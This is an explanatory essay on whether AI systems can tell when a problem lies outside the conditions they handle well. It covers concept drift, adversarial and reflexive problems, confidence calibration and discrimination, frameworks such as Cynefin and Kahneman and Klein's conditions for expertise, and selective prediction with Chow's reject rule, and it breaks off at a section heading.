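# Can AI Systems Recognize When a Problem Is Outside the Regime They Handle Well?

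## What it means for a problem to lie outside a system's regime

In machine learning, engineers run a training procedure that adjusts a program until its output fits a large body of past data, instead of writing its rules by hand. They then apply the program to new cases. This is how they build spam filters, price forecasting systems, and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of a text. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, describes models that do very well until they unexpectedly fail, struggle with tasks too unlike their training data, and have little sense of when to be confident.

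A system's *regime* is the set of conditions under which its learned patterns keep giving good results. A problem lies outside the regime when those conditions don't hold, even if the system has performed well until then. The practical question is whether the system can notice this in time and do something other than answer as usual.

The limit comes from the way learning works. In the textbook account, a process D generates cases, and training searches for the settings that give the lowest average error on them. The account assumes that the future resembles the past, so D is the same before and after training, and that the world does not react to the learner, so D is the same whichever settings the engineers choose. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes D as an immutable process, "impervious to any model's predictions".

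Ordinary testing relies on the same assumption. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) points out that the usual methods take the data collected during design, train on one part and test on another. Both parts come from the same D, so a high score indicates how well the system will do if D stays the same, but very little about how it will do if D changes.

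### Three ways the past can mislead

Suppose a manufacturer uses a purchasing assistant trained on ten years of invoices and market reports to forecast whether a supplier's price for steel brackets will fall within the month. If the assistant forecasts a fall, the firm waits; otherwise it buys.

In the old records, full warehouses usually came before a price cut. After the government puts a tariff on imported steel, sellers hold on to the stock they imported cheaply, and full warehouses come before a price increase. The problem has become *nonstationary*, meaning that the relation between the system's input and the right answer changes over time. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift. The assistant's input may look normal, since warehouses have been full before. Nobody is trying to fool the firm, and a year of invoices from after the tariff would again be decent training data.

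A problem is *adversarial* when another agent with opposed interests observes the system and adapts to it. In the same example without the tariff, the supplier's sales manager works out that the firm buys whenever prices have crept up for two weeks, and starts raising the list price slightly before each order falls due. More data alone doesn't solve this problem, because the supplier's own pricing produces the data.

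In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) worked out how far a seller can exploit a buyer that follows a common type of learning rule, which nearly always picks the bid with the best total payoff so far. Each round, the seller offers one item, worth 25 cents to the buyer half the time, 50 cents a quarter of the time and a dollar a quarter of the time. In the first 600 of 1,200 rounds, a one-dollar bid gets the item free. In the last 600, the same bid costs a dollar, but the buyer keeps making it because of the surplus from the free rounds. The buyer stops bidding a dollar for 25-cent items only around round 800, and it pays double the value of 50-cent items until the end. The seller collects about $400, compared with $300 from the best fixed price.

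The buyer looks foolish only to someone who knows how the example is built. Braverman and colleagues point out that a buyer in the middle of the game cannot tell whether the high prices will last or are a temporary exception. They also construct a different learning rule that protects the buyer, because the seller can do essentially no better against it than the fixed price.

An average error rate is also misleading when an opponent can choose the inputs. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that an attacker can search for a single input that causes a mistake and then send it every time. If the assistant errs on two percent of past cases, a supplier who finds one of those cases may be able to make it err on nearly every order.

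In the last version, the supplier pays no attention to the firm's habits. The assistant forecasts that the price will hold, the firm places an order five times its usual size, the order empties the warehouse, and the price jumps. A *reflexive* problem is one in which the system's prediction or action changes the outcome it is about. The forecast may have been right for a firm that stayed out of the market. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who study this under the name performative prediction, give everyday examples in which making a prediction causes it to fail or makes it more likely to come true. A traffic service predicts a quiet road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. A video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click.

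These properties overlap, and researchers draw the borders differently. For Biggio and colleagues, an adaptive adversary makes a problem highly nonstationary. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats reflexivity as a shift in the data caused by deploying a model, and suggests that adversarial attacks can count as a case of it. The properties can also occur separately. The tariff changed the market with no opponent and no influence from the firm, and a reflexive problem can be steady. In the basic theory that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out, deploying the same model always leads to the same data. A firm that has placed the same huge order every month therefore already has the effect of those orders in its records, and runs into trouble when it changes the order.

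In practice, drift and an adversary differ mainly in how useful new data is. New invoices help after a tariff, but a scheming supplier can use its invoices to mislead, so a month of small orders gives little clue to what would happen with a large one. Biggio and colleagues similarly distinguish testing for drift, which measures how quickly a system recovers after a change, from testing against an adversary, which has to find the system's weak points before it goes into use.

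### Difficulty, missing knowledge and chance

A problem can be extremely hard and have none of these properties. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code was the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. In Rubinstein's run, one such checker went through 1,484,729 declarations without an error.

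This problem about primes is among those that have resisted mathematicians the longest, but the rules of proof and the primes themselves stayed the same throughout the attempt. A system working under those conditions has little need to sense its own limits, because a checker catches its failures and it can discard them, even a thousand times.

Any language model can write a polite counteroffer when haggling, but the outcome depends on who receives it, and each side hides what it would accept. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes Project Deal, a demonstration in which Claude agents traded Anthropic employees' real belongings without human involvement during the negotiations. More capable agents sold for more and bought for less than weaker ones. An agent that does well against one counterpart may lose money to the next, even when the written task is the same.

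Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a game with a similarly simple goal, to collect key fragments on a small grid and leave by the door. The game's conditions shift every 25 steps, every 50 steps it may move the player elsewhere, and at step 100 the player's actions become less reliable or more costly. On the smallest grid, the best of five models, Gemini 3 Pro, finished 25 of its 50 games, and the weakest finished one. The game also had hidden rules and noisy observations, so these figures do not isolate the effect of change. They do suggest that how simple a goal is to state can be a poor guide to how well a model will do.

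A problem can have fixed rules and still lie outside a system's regime. The Yale Review describes a 2025 finding by Apple researchers that every model they tested did substantially worse on grade-school word problems when the researchers added an irrelevant remark (for example, that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average). The arithmetic was the same, and nobody had adapted to anything. The most likely explanation is that the questions no longer looked like the ones the models had learned from. *Distribution shift* means any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Tariffs, opponents and large orders are common causes, but there are others.

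Sometimes a system simply lacks a fact. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a question about which US television station first showed a Canadian reality series. The answer is settled, and a search would probably find it. A purchasing assistant that has never seen the supplier's discount table lacks facts in the same way.

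A system can also be wrong by chance on problems within its regime. If prices fall in seven months out of ten after warehouses fill up, for reasons that no record captures, an assistant that forecasts a fall at 70 percent is working well within its regime, but it will be wrong three times in ten. To an outside observer, one of those misses looks the same as the first miss after a tariff. Yona and colleagues argue that a single confidence number cannot convey such distinctions, because a model's uncertainty may come from an ambiguous question or from a lack of knowledge, and the reader needs to know which.

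### Measuring confidence

Still, most research starts from a single number, *confidence*, which is the probability a system assigns to its own answer or attempt being correct. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark for self-monitoring in language models, separates the ability to produce right answers from the ability to tell which answers are right. It holds that a model with fewer right answers but accurate warnings is often more useful.

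A confidence number can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, and is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain AUROC as a bet that, when you draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, the correct one has higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets you would win, with a tie counting as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

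Here are ten invented forecasts, five from before the tariff and five from after, with the confidence that three purchasing assistants might assign to each.

| Forecast | Outcome | Constant assistant | Overconfident assistant | Tariff-aware assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before tariff | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2, before tariff | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 3, before tariff | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
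| 4, before tariff | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 5, before tariff | wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 6, after tariff | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 7, after tariff | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 8, after tariff | wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 9, after tariff | wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 10, after tariff | wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Average confidence (share right: 0.60) | | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
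| AUROC | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The constant assistant is perfectly calibrated over the ten cases, but its confidence does not separate its correct forecasts from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues use a constant 0.6 to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. The assistant's confidence also stayed at 0.6 when the tariff changed its accuracy. Its forecasts were right four times out of five before the tariff and twice out of five after it, so 0.6 was too low at first and then too high. The overconfident assistant is badly calibrated, but a buyer who ignored every forecast below 0.95 would have relied only on correct ones.

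The tariff-aware assistant is calibrated in both periods. Its AUROC is 0.71. Of the 24 possible pairs of one success and one failure, the success has the higher confidence in 12 and ties in 10, and counting each tie as half gives 17 out of 24. Real systems have about the same AUROC. Yona and colleagues found values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in published work on factual questions.

This assistant separates right forecasts from wrong ones only by detecting the tariff, though, and within either period it gives every forecast the same number. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives a more extreme example, with ten answers to each of two questions. Nine answers to the first question are right and all ten get a score of one; one answer to the second is right and all ten get a score of zero. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5. Detecting a change of regime depends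 on the coarser skill of telling the two periods apart, which the tariff-aware assistant has. But a good pooled AUROC on an ordinary test may reflect only an ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, which is no evidence that a system would detect a tariff.

### Signal, report and action

Recognizing a problem outside the regime takes three steps. The system needs a signal that differs between the cases it handles well and the cases it does not, it has to report that signal, and the signal has to change what happens next. Psychologists make a similar distinction between monitoring and control, and the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. Reporting is a separate step here because what a model says about its confidence can differ from both the signal and what happens next.

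Sarfati and colleagues show the first gap. They studied a language model trained for forecasting, and used its internal activity to train probes, small classifiers that predict whether a forecast will come true. When the model stated 93 percent confidence, it was right 70 percent of the time. On average, its stated confidence differed from the actual success rate by 9.3 percentage points, while the probe's estimate differed by 4.4. The two ranked correct forecasts above incorrect ones about equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76. The model's internal activity could therefore yield a better-calibrated estimate than the one it stated. But the researchers needed thousands of scored forecasts to extract that estimate, so the result doesn't show that the model could have used it.

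When the same experiment used questions from a different news source, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell to 0.59 and the probe's average miss rose to 14 points. A confidence signal is a learned pattern with its own regime, so it can fail in the conditions it should flag.

A model can also report doubt and still answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence exceeds λ/(1+λ), which is 91 percent for a penalty of 10 and 99 percent for a penalty of 100. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. When the researchers applied this threshold to each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer, all ten models scored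 better on a very hard exam. GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to roughly zero.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. Its experiments first measured a model's confidence on a set of questions, then presented the same questions with abstention allowed, to test whether confidence governs abstention. The two results may be compatible, because a model could save its rare abstentions for the questions it is least sure of and still fail to abstain more often as the penalty for mistakes rises.

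Abstaining is only one way a system can respond to a signal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists switching strategy, checking an intermediate result, asking for help and stopping. To *abstain* is to give no definite answer, by declining, saying one does not know or asking for what is missing. To *defer* is to pass the case to a named person or system to decide. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) examines models that can either carry out their own decision or hand it to a human, and finds that some lean toward handing over and others toward going ahead. Stating the downsides in the prompt had no effect by itself but helped when combined with extended reasoning.

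A system can also gather evidence or change its method, depending on what has gone wrong. After the tariff, the purchasing assistant might drop the older invoices and retrain on the new ones. Asking the supplier that has learned its habits for more price data would be a mistake, and inviting sealed bids from several sellers would be better. The firm could place a small part of the large order first and watch the price. Declining to forecast the price would not help the firm if it still placed the whole order.

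## Frameworks that sort problems by kind, from Cynefin to wicked learning environments

The purchasing assistant needs one remedy after a tariff, another against a scheming supplier, and a third before a very large order. Long before language models existed, management theorists and psychologists studied a similar difficulty in people, who often don't notice when a method that works well on one kind of problem fails on another. Several of them devised schemes that sort problems by kind, partly to help people choose a method for each. If such a scheme worked from a description of the problem alone, an AI system could use it to check whether its usual method was safe for each new task.

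### Cynefin

Dave Snowden began developing Cynefin (pronounced kuh-NEV-in, from a Welsh word for habitat) at IBM in 1999. *The new dynamics of strategy* (Kurtz and Snowden, 2003) described it in detail, and *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (Snowden and Boone, 2007) adapted it for managers. The framework has four main domains, which differ in how cause relates to effect, and each has its own sequence of actions.

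| Domain | Name in 2003 | Cause and effect | Order of action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Known | Stable and obvious to everyone | Sense, categorize, respond | A borrower pays too little, and a clerk follows the loan terms |
| Complicated | Knowable | Stable, but finding it takes analysis or expertise | Sense, analyze, respond | A mechanic diagnoses a knocking engine |
| Complex | Complex | Visible only in retrospect, and may not repeat | Probe, sense, respond | Engineers improvise a rescue for Apollo 13 from the materials on board |
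| Chaotic | Chaos | No relation that anyone can perceive | Act, sense, respond | The events of September 11, 2001 |

Sensing means taking in the facts. In the clear domain, a person then matches them to a familiar type of case and applies its rule. In the complicated domain there may be several good answers, and an expert works out one of them. Probing means trying something small whose failure the organization can tolerate, then building on whatever works. In the chaotic domain there is no time even to probe, so someone has to restore some order before looking for patterns.

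Snowden and Boone use a Ferrari and a rainforest to illustrate the difference between complicated and complex. A good mechanic can take the car apart and put it back together unchanged, but the forest keeps changing as species die out and farmers divert its water. Kurtz and Snowden describe a group of West Point graduates who had to manage a kindergarten's playtime. They set objectives, prepared backup plans, and produced chaos. The experienced teachers let the children start freely, then encouraged the play they liked and broke up the play they didn't.

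In a fifth state, which Kurtz and Snowden call disorder, nobody knows which domain applies. People tend to treat the situation as belonging to the domain where they feel most capable, so those who prefer stability write rules and experts commission research. Snowden and Boone recommend splitting the situation into parts and assigning each part to a domain. A program that can only forecast cannot do this, and treats every situation as a forecasting problem.

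A situation can also change domain. Snowden and Boone place the clear domain next to the chaotic one because collapses into chaos most often follow a long success that has made people complacent. Kurtz and Snowden add that the longer a stable period lasts, the more likely a collapse becomes, because decision makers don't see what falls outside the pattern they expect. A firm that had automated its bracket orders after ten quiet years would be in this position when the tariff arrived.

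### When experience teaches the right lesson

In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) summarizes a paper in which the psychologist Robin Hogarth and colleagues compare the information a person learns from, L, with the information that matters when the person applies the lesson, T. In a *kind* learning environment, the two match closely. In a *wicked* one, L covers only part of T, contains things that T does not, or is unrelated to T. For a machine-learning system, L is the training data and T is the data it meets in use, so a wicked environment is much the same as distribution shift.

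Hogarth also distinguishes kind from wicked domains by their feedback. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives the example of a meteorologist, whose domain is kind because feedback on a forecast is accurate and reliable. In a wicked domain the feedback is biased or never comes.

One example of a wicked learning environment is the hospital ward of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands in between, and so infected the patients. In the terms used for AI systems, this is a reflexive problem, because checking the prediction helped make it come true. The physician would have scored well on any test that compared confidence with outcomes.

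Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out that in computer security an attacker is trying to make the environment wicked. Hogarth's term therefore fits all three of the purchasing assistant's problems. That makes it a useful warning, but we can't tell from it whether to retrain, invite sealed bids or place a smaller order.

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flawed judgment, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person can identify and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous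 feedback. The second condition depends on the first because, as Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

A regular environment can still involve luck. Kahneman and Klein count poker as regular because skilled players learn to find favorable bets, even though they lose some of them. They consider the price of a single stock close to unpredictable, since any public information that could predict it would already have moved the price. A professional's tasks can also differ in whether they meet the conditions, so an auditor who is reliable on accounts receivable may do much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

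Kahneman and Klein argue that people have no inner marker that separates a skilled intuition from a bad one, and that a set of flimsy facts can produce strong confidence if the facts agree with each other. An AI system that relied on its own confidence to recognize its limits could have the same problem. Experts can be good at noticing that a case is unusual, but Kahneman and Klein regard this as recognizing a pattern in the world, not as inspecting the source of one's own judgment. They recommend looking at the environment and at the judge's history of learning it. Engineers could similarly check whether an AI system's task has stable cues and whether its training data included accurate outcomes, without relying on the system's stated confidence.

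### Wicked problems and unknowable odds

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber had used the word *wicked* earlier, in a different sense, to describe problems of public policy in 1973. Levine lists their ten features of such problems in *can AI solve “wicked problems”?*. For example, a wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no point at which anyone can declare it finished. Its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false. Experiments are impossible or unethical, and the planner has no right to be wrong, because the results affect other people and nobody can undo them.

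When a town debates closing a school, parents may see a threat to the neighborhood while taxpayers see a budget gap. The town might fully understand the effects of closing and still have a wicked problem, because people disagree about what the town should aim for. Cynefin sorts problems by how cause relates to effect, so it doesn't separate this dispute from a technical question. The two frameworks also give conflicting advice. Snowden and Boone recommend experiments that are safe to fail, but Rittel and Webber deny that a wicked problem allows any.

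In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where probabilities are known or can be worked out, from *uncertainty*, where they are unknowable. An insurer with records of thousands of similar houses faces risk. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in the journal Strategy Science, places most strategic decisions under uncertainty. A throw of a fair die is clearly a case of risk, but people who use Cynefin might disagree about which domain it belongs to, since the odds are obvious and no ordinary analysis will predict the next number.

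Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty matters for any method that relies on confidence. An insurer can check a stated probability of 70 percent against many similar cases. A firm considering an entirely new technology has no such record. A system may still state 70 percent, but nobody has a basis for calling that number calibrated.

### Four cases

The schemes classify the same problems differently. One of these problems is a bank run, in which depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money, which can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. Richardson (2026), in *Why GenAI-based coding agents are a complex domain in Cynefin*, classes income tax calculation as complicated, and Kahneman and Klein treat chess as a regular environment. The other entries below are based on the schemes' definitions, and some are open to dispute.

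| Case | Cynefin | Hogarth | Kahneman and Klein | Rittel and Webber | Knight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return | Clear with one salary, complicated with many exceptions | Kind in its rules, wicked where errors go unnoticed | Regular; accountants get practice, most taxpayers don't | Not wicked | Mostly neither, since the rules fix the answer |
| Chess position | Complicated | Kind | Regular, with years of practice available | Not wicked | Neither; the doubt comes from the number of possible continuations |
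| Salary negotiation | Complex | Wicked, since a candidate rarely learns what the employer would have paid | Partly regular; recruiters get practice, candidates get little | Mostly not, since it ends with a contract or a refusal | Uncertainty for a candidate, nearer to risk for a recruiter with records |
| Bank run | Complex beforehand, chaotic once the queue forms | Wicked, since calm years mislead and fear fulfills itself | Too rare for much practice | Partly, since it is irreversible and someone must bear the losses | Uncertainty |

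Cynefin puts a difficult tax return and a chess position in the same category because an expert can analyze both, but the two provide very different feedback. A chess player who overlooks a threat soon loses a piece. A taxpayer can claim the same improper deduction for ten years, hear nothing, and assume it is allowed. A system trained on returns that the tax office accepted could learn that the deduction is correct.

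The negotiation and the bank run are both wicked in Hogarth's sense, but they call for different responses under Cynefin. A job candidate can ask about a signing bonus and see how the employer reacts. A regulator can't let one bank fail just to find out whether depositors at other banks will panic, and has to act first, for example by guaranteeing deposits. Even when a run has only just begun, Rittel and Webber's warning against experiments is more useful than Cynefin's advice for complex situations.

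Chess and salary negotiations both involve an opponent with opposed interests, but Cynefin puts them in different domains. Kahneman and Klein call poker regular, although its players hide their cards. The likely reason is that a chess or poker opponent can surprise a player only within fixed rules, while an employer can change the job title, let the deadline pass or withdraw the offer. The presence of an adversary is therefore weak evidence that a problem lies outside a system's regime, and it matters more whether rules limit what the adversary can do.

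### Sorting a problem before acting on it

The sorting above relied on ordinary knowledge about the four cases. A system facing an unfamiliar problem has less knowledge to use. If, as Cynefin holds, people can understand a complex situation only in retrospect, a system that must choose a method in advance lacks the evidence for choosing it.

The difficulty is worse because, as Kurtz and Snowden note, patterns in a complex situation may repeat for a time. Nobody can inspect what produces these patterns, so nobody can be sure they will continue, and while they last, the data look just like data from an ordered situation. Kurtz and Snowden also hold that every diagnostic outside the ordered domains is an intervention, so a probe can change what it was meant to reveal.

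Suppose a candidate receives two identically worded job offers, one from a public agency with a fixed pay scale and one from a founder who can pay whatever seems worthwhile. The candidate can't tell from the letters that the offers differ in this way, and asks both employers for five percent more. The agency sends its pay scale, which shows that the problem was clear all along. The founder hesitates and now knows that the candidate wants more money, so the request has changed the negotiation the candidate was trying to classify.

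A problem's description still gives some evidence of its domain. Snowden and Boone list typical marks of a complex system, such as many interacting parts, small changes with disproportionate effects, and a history that nobody can reverse. Most people would guess from the description alone that a salary negotiation is complex. That guess is reasonable for negotiations in general, but it is wrong for the one with the public agency. So the argument from Cynefin's definitions rules out a final answer from the description but allows a provisional one, which a system could test wherever a low-stakes probe exists. In a bank run, or before an order too large for a small trial to be informative, the system may have only the provisional answer.

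Snowden and Boone also suggest that a situation is probably complex when the right answer stays elusive and someone must decide on incomplete data. But a problem can resist analysis just because it is hard, as the Riemann hypothesis did for more than 150 years. A system that took repeated failure as a sign of complexity would have misclassified it.

Sometimes only a long record of outcomes shows which kind of problem it is. Kahneman and Klein recall that when the psychologist Philip Tetlock set out to study experts' long-term political forecasts, the result was not obvious. Fifteen years later, it was clear that the experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. A problem can also change kind after it has been sorted correctly. Kurtz and Snowden compare one type of boundary between domains to a high plateau in mist, where walkers may not realize they have crossed it until they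 fall off the far side.

### Sorting or making sense

Critics say Cynefin is confusing, lacks a rigorous foundation and covers too few contexts. They also find some of its terms ambiguous, such as *known*, *knowable*, *sense* and *categorize*. In 2024 Snowden conceded that the meaning of *chaos* may have been less clear than he had assumed. He had mainly intended the mathematical sense, but other writers say the framework uses the everyday one.

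Empirical support for the framework is thin, as Kurtz and Snowden acknowledge. They see its value more in its effect on the people who use it than in logical argument or empirical verification. Much of their support consists of stories from workshops. In one, participants wrote imaginary histories of their organization, each of which had to include an accident. When they placed every item on the framework, only the accidents fell in the chaos domain, and one participant said, "We are being complacent, aren't we?" The story suggests that the exercise can be illuminating, but it gives no reason to think that a team told to probe will do better than a team told to analyze.

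Cynefin's developers answer the charge of vagueness by saying that the framework is for making sense of a situation, not categorizing it. In a typical workshop, people first arrange their own examples between four corners and draw the boundaries afterward. One group might put the internet's influence on globalization in the complex domain while another puts it in the knowable domain. In a classification scheme, that disagreement would be a failure of reliability, but here it teaches both groups something about their perspectives.

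This is a fair defense of the workshop, but it fits less well with how people have come to use the framework, starting with Snowden and Boone. They write that the framework "sorts the issues facing leaders into five contexts" and urge managers to identify the context correctly. *Tool 21*, a guide from Wageningen University and Research, asks users where their case belongs, though it adds that parts of one problem usually belong to different domains.

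The defense also doesn't help a system that must decide whether to answer, abstain or defer, because that system needs a label that predicts which method will work. Researchers could check whether Cynefin supplies one by having several people independently label past cases from descriptions written before anyone knew the outcome. If the labels agreed, the researchers could then check whether probing had worked better than analysis in the cases labeled complex.

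### Attempts to place AI in these schemes

*Mean Articulation Machines* ranks tasks by how far language models can get with patterns in existing text. The title refers to the models' tendency to express what their training text most often contains. Summarizing documents and applying a standard business framework are the easiest tasks. Analogies and routine calculations come next, followed by deduction and causal reasoning. Judgment under Knight's uncertainty, long-range planning and ideas that contradict an established consensus are the hardest.

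Some of its best evidence comes from experiments that McCoy and colleagues published in 2023. Models of the time could decode text in which every letter was shifted 13 places along the alphabet, a cipher common on the internet. They failed when the shift was 2 or 8 places, although the rule is equally simple. They also recalled the birthdays of famous people 99 percent of the time, but those of rarely mentioned people about 23 percent of the time.

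These results show that the kind of problem doesn't determine whether a system handles it well. Shifting letters by two places is about as clear as a problem gets under Cynefin, since anyone can follow the rule and check the result, yet those models did not do it well. A later model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A perfect Cynefin label would have predicted neither outcome, because the domains describe how cause relates to effect for people, while a system's regime also depends on what it learned from.

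At the hard end of its scale, *Mean Articulation Machines* holds that the models' architecture puts novel scientific breakthroughs out of reach, but the 2026 proof refutes this for mathematics. The paper also argues that, under Knight's uncertainty, models help with the familiar parts of a decision and falter where the training text has nothing relevant. This claim is harder to assess because, as the paper notes, no benchmark measures judgment under such radical uncertainty. It therefore rests mainly on an argument from architecture, which also led to the wrong conclusion about breakthroughs.

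Richardson, a software architect and consultant, applies Cynefin to the use of AI. Programming languages and databases are clear or complicated, because they follow stable rules that a developer can look up. Working with a coding agent (a language model that writes and changes software) is complex, because nobody can fully predict what a prompt will produce. A small change in wording can have a large effect, and a prompt that works with one version of a model may fail with the next. Richardson concludes that companies should run small experiments and test the results automatically, instead of prescribing one correct way to use the agents.

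The advice is sensible, though Richardson supports it with argument rather than data. Richardson's weakest explanation for the unpredictability is that models generate text partly at random. Randomness alone would make this a case of risk, because a team could run the same prompt a thousand times and measure how often it fails. The other reasons, changing model versions and interaction with a growing body of code, are stronger because they can invalidate earlier measurements.

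If Richardson is right, a model's classification of a problem as complicated or complex may also change with the wording of the prompt, so anyone relying on it would want to ask in several ways and compare the answers.

Levine asked ChatGPT and Claude whether AI can resolve wicked problems. ChatGPT's answer was that it can't, because such problems involve values that a computation cannot legitimately choose. Claude's answer emphasized that the people involved can't agree on what the problem is. Levine suspects that the models decline such problems because their developers have so far told them to. But the question already contained the label, and a model can repeat the textbook account of wicked problems without being able to recognize one. A better test would describe the quarrel over the school without using the word *wicked* and check whether the model looks for a single correct answer.

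A similar test for Cynefin would need an answer key, which is difficult to write when informed groups place the same item in different domains. Researchers have tested language models on the narrower task of sorting questions by whether they have a justifiable answer, which is easier to score.

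## Selective prediction, or answering only when confident enough

A system that can't tell what kind of problem it faces may still be able to identify individual cases it is likely to get wrong. In *selective prediction*, the system answers when its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. This requires a confidence score for each answer, but no theory of why a case is difficult. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out where to set the threshold decades before language models existed.

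### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and abstaining carries a penalty of d, a number between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right has an average penalty of 1 − p. This is lower than the penalty for abstaining when p is larger than 1 − d, and equal to it when p is exactly 1 − d. Chow's rule is therefore to answer only when confidence is at least 1 − d. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) presents it as the optimal way to trade errors against rejections.

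If a wrong price forecast costs the manufacturer $1,000 and leaving the question open costs $100 in delays, d is 0.1, and the purchasing assistant should forecast only when it is at least 90 percent confident. If the delays cost $600, the threshold drops to 40 percent. The assistant should then never abstain, because it is choosing between only two answers, a fall and no fall, and its confidence in the more likely one is always at least 50 percent.

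Some firms cannot quantify the harm of an abstention. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative in which the user sets a maximum error rate for accepted predictions, and the system accepts as many cases as it can without exceeding that rate.

Chow's derivation takes p to be the true probability, but a real system has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An assistant that is overconfident only when it forecasts a fall could have a stricter threshold for falls. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) recounts a more general objection by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, who argued in 2016 that a confidence threshold is usually suboptimal unless the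 predictor is already the best possible one. They trained a second function alongside the predictor to decide when to abstain.

### Coverage and selective risk

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes a selective system by its *coverage*, the share of cases it answers, and its *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. A *risk-coverage curve* plots the risk at every level of coverage, so a user can see what share of cases the system must leave unanswered to reach a given error rate.

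Suppose a system has a confidence of 0.95 in 600 of 1,000 cases and 0.60 in the other 400, and each number matches the share it gets right. If it answers everything, it makes 30 errors in the upper group and 160 in the lower one, an error rate of 19 percent. If it answers only the upper group, coverage is 60 percent and selective risk is 5 percent. A user who accepts a selective risk of 10 percent could let it answer another 100 cases, picked at random from the lower group, which would bring the total to 70 errors in 700 answers.

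Now suppose that conditions change and the true accuracy in the upper group falls to 0.70, while the system's confidence stays at 0.95. Coverage is still 60 percent, but 180 of the 600 answers are wrong, so selective risk is 30 percent. The system's output doesn't show the drop in accuracy, because the confidence numbers and the rate of abstention are the same as before. A firm can detect it only by comparing the answers with actual outcomes, and if it forecasts a month ahead, it has to wait a month for those.

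The costs below count 1 for each error and 0.1 for each abstention.

| Policy | Coverage | Error rate before | Error rate after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 19% | 34% | 190 | 340 |
| Answer the upper group | 60% | 5% | 30% | 70 | 220 |
| Never answer | 0% | none | none | 100 | 100 |

Before the change, selective answering has the lowest total loss of the three policies. Afterward, its loss is more than twice that of never answering. With the true probabilities, Chow's rule would have abstained on all 1,000 cases, since both 0.70 and 0.60 are below 0.90. The confidence numbers still rank the two groups correctly, but a threshold also depends on their values, which are now wrong.

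### What the theory guarantees

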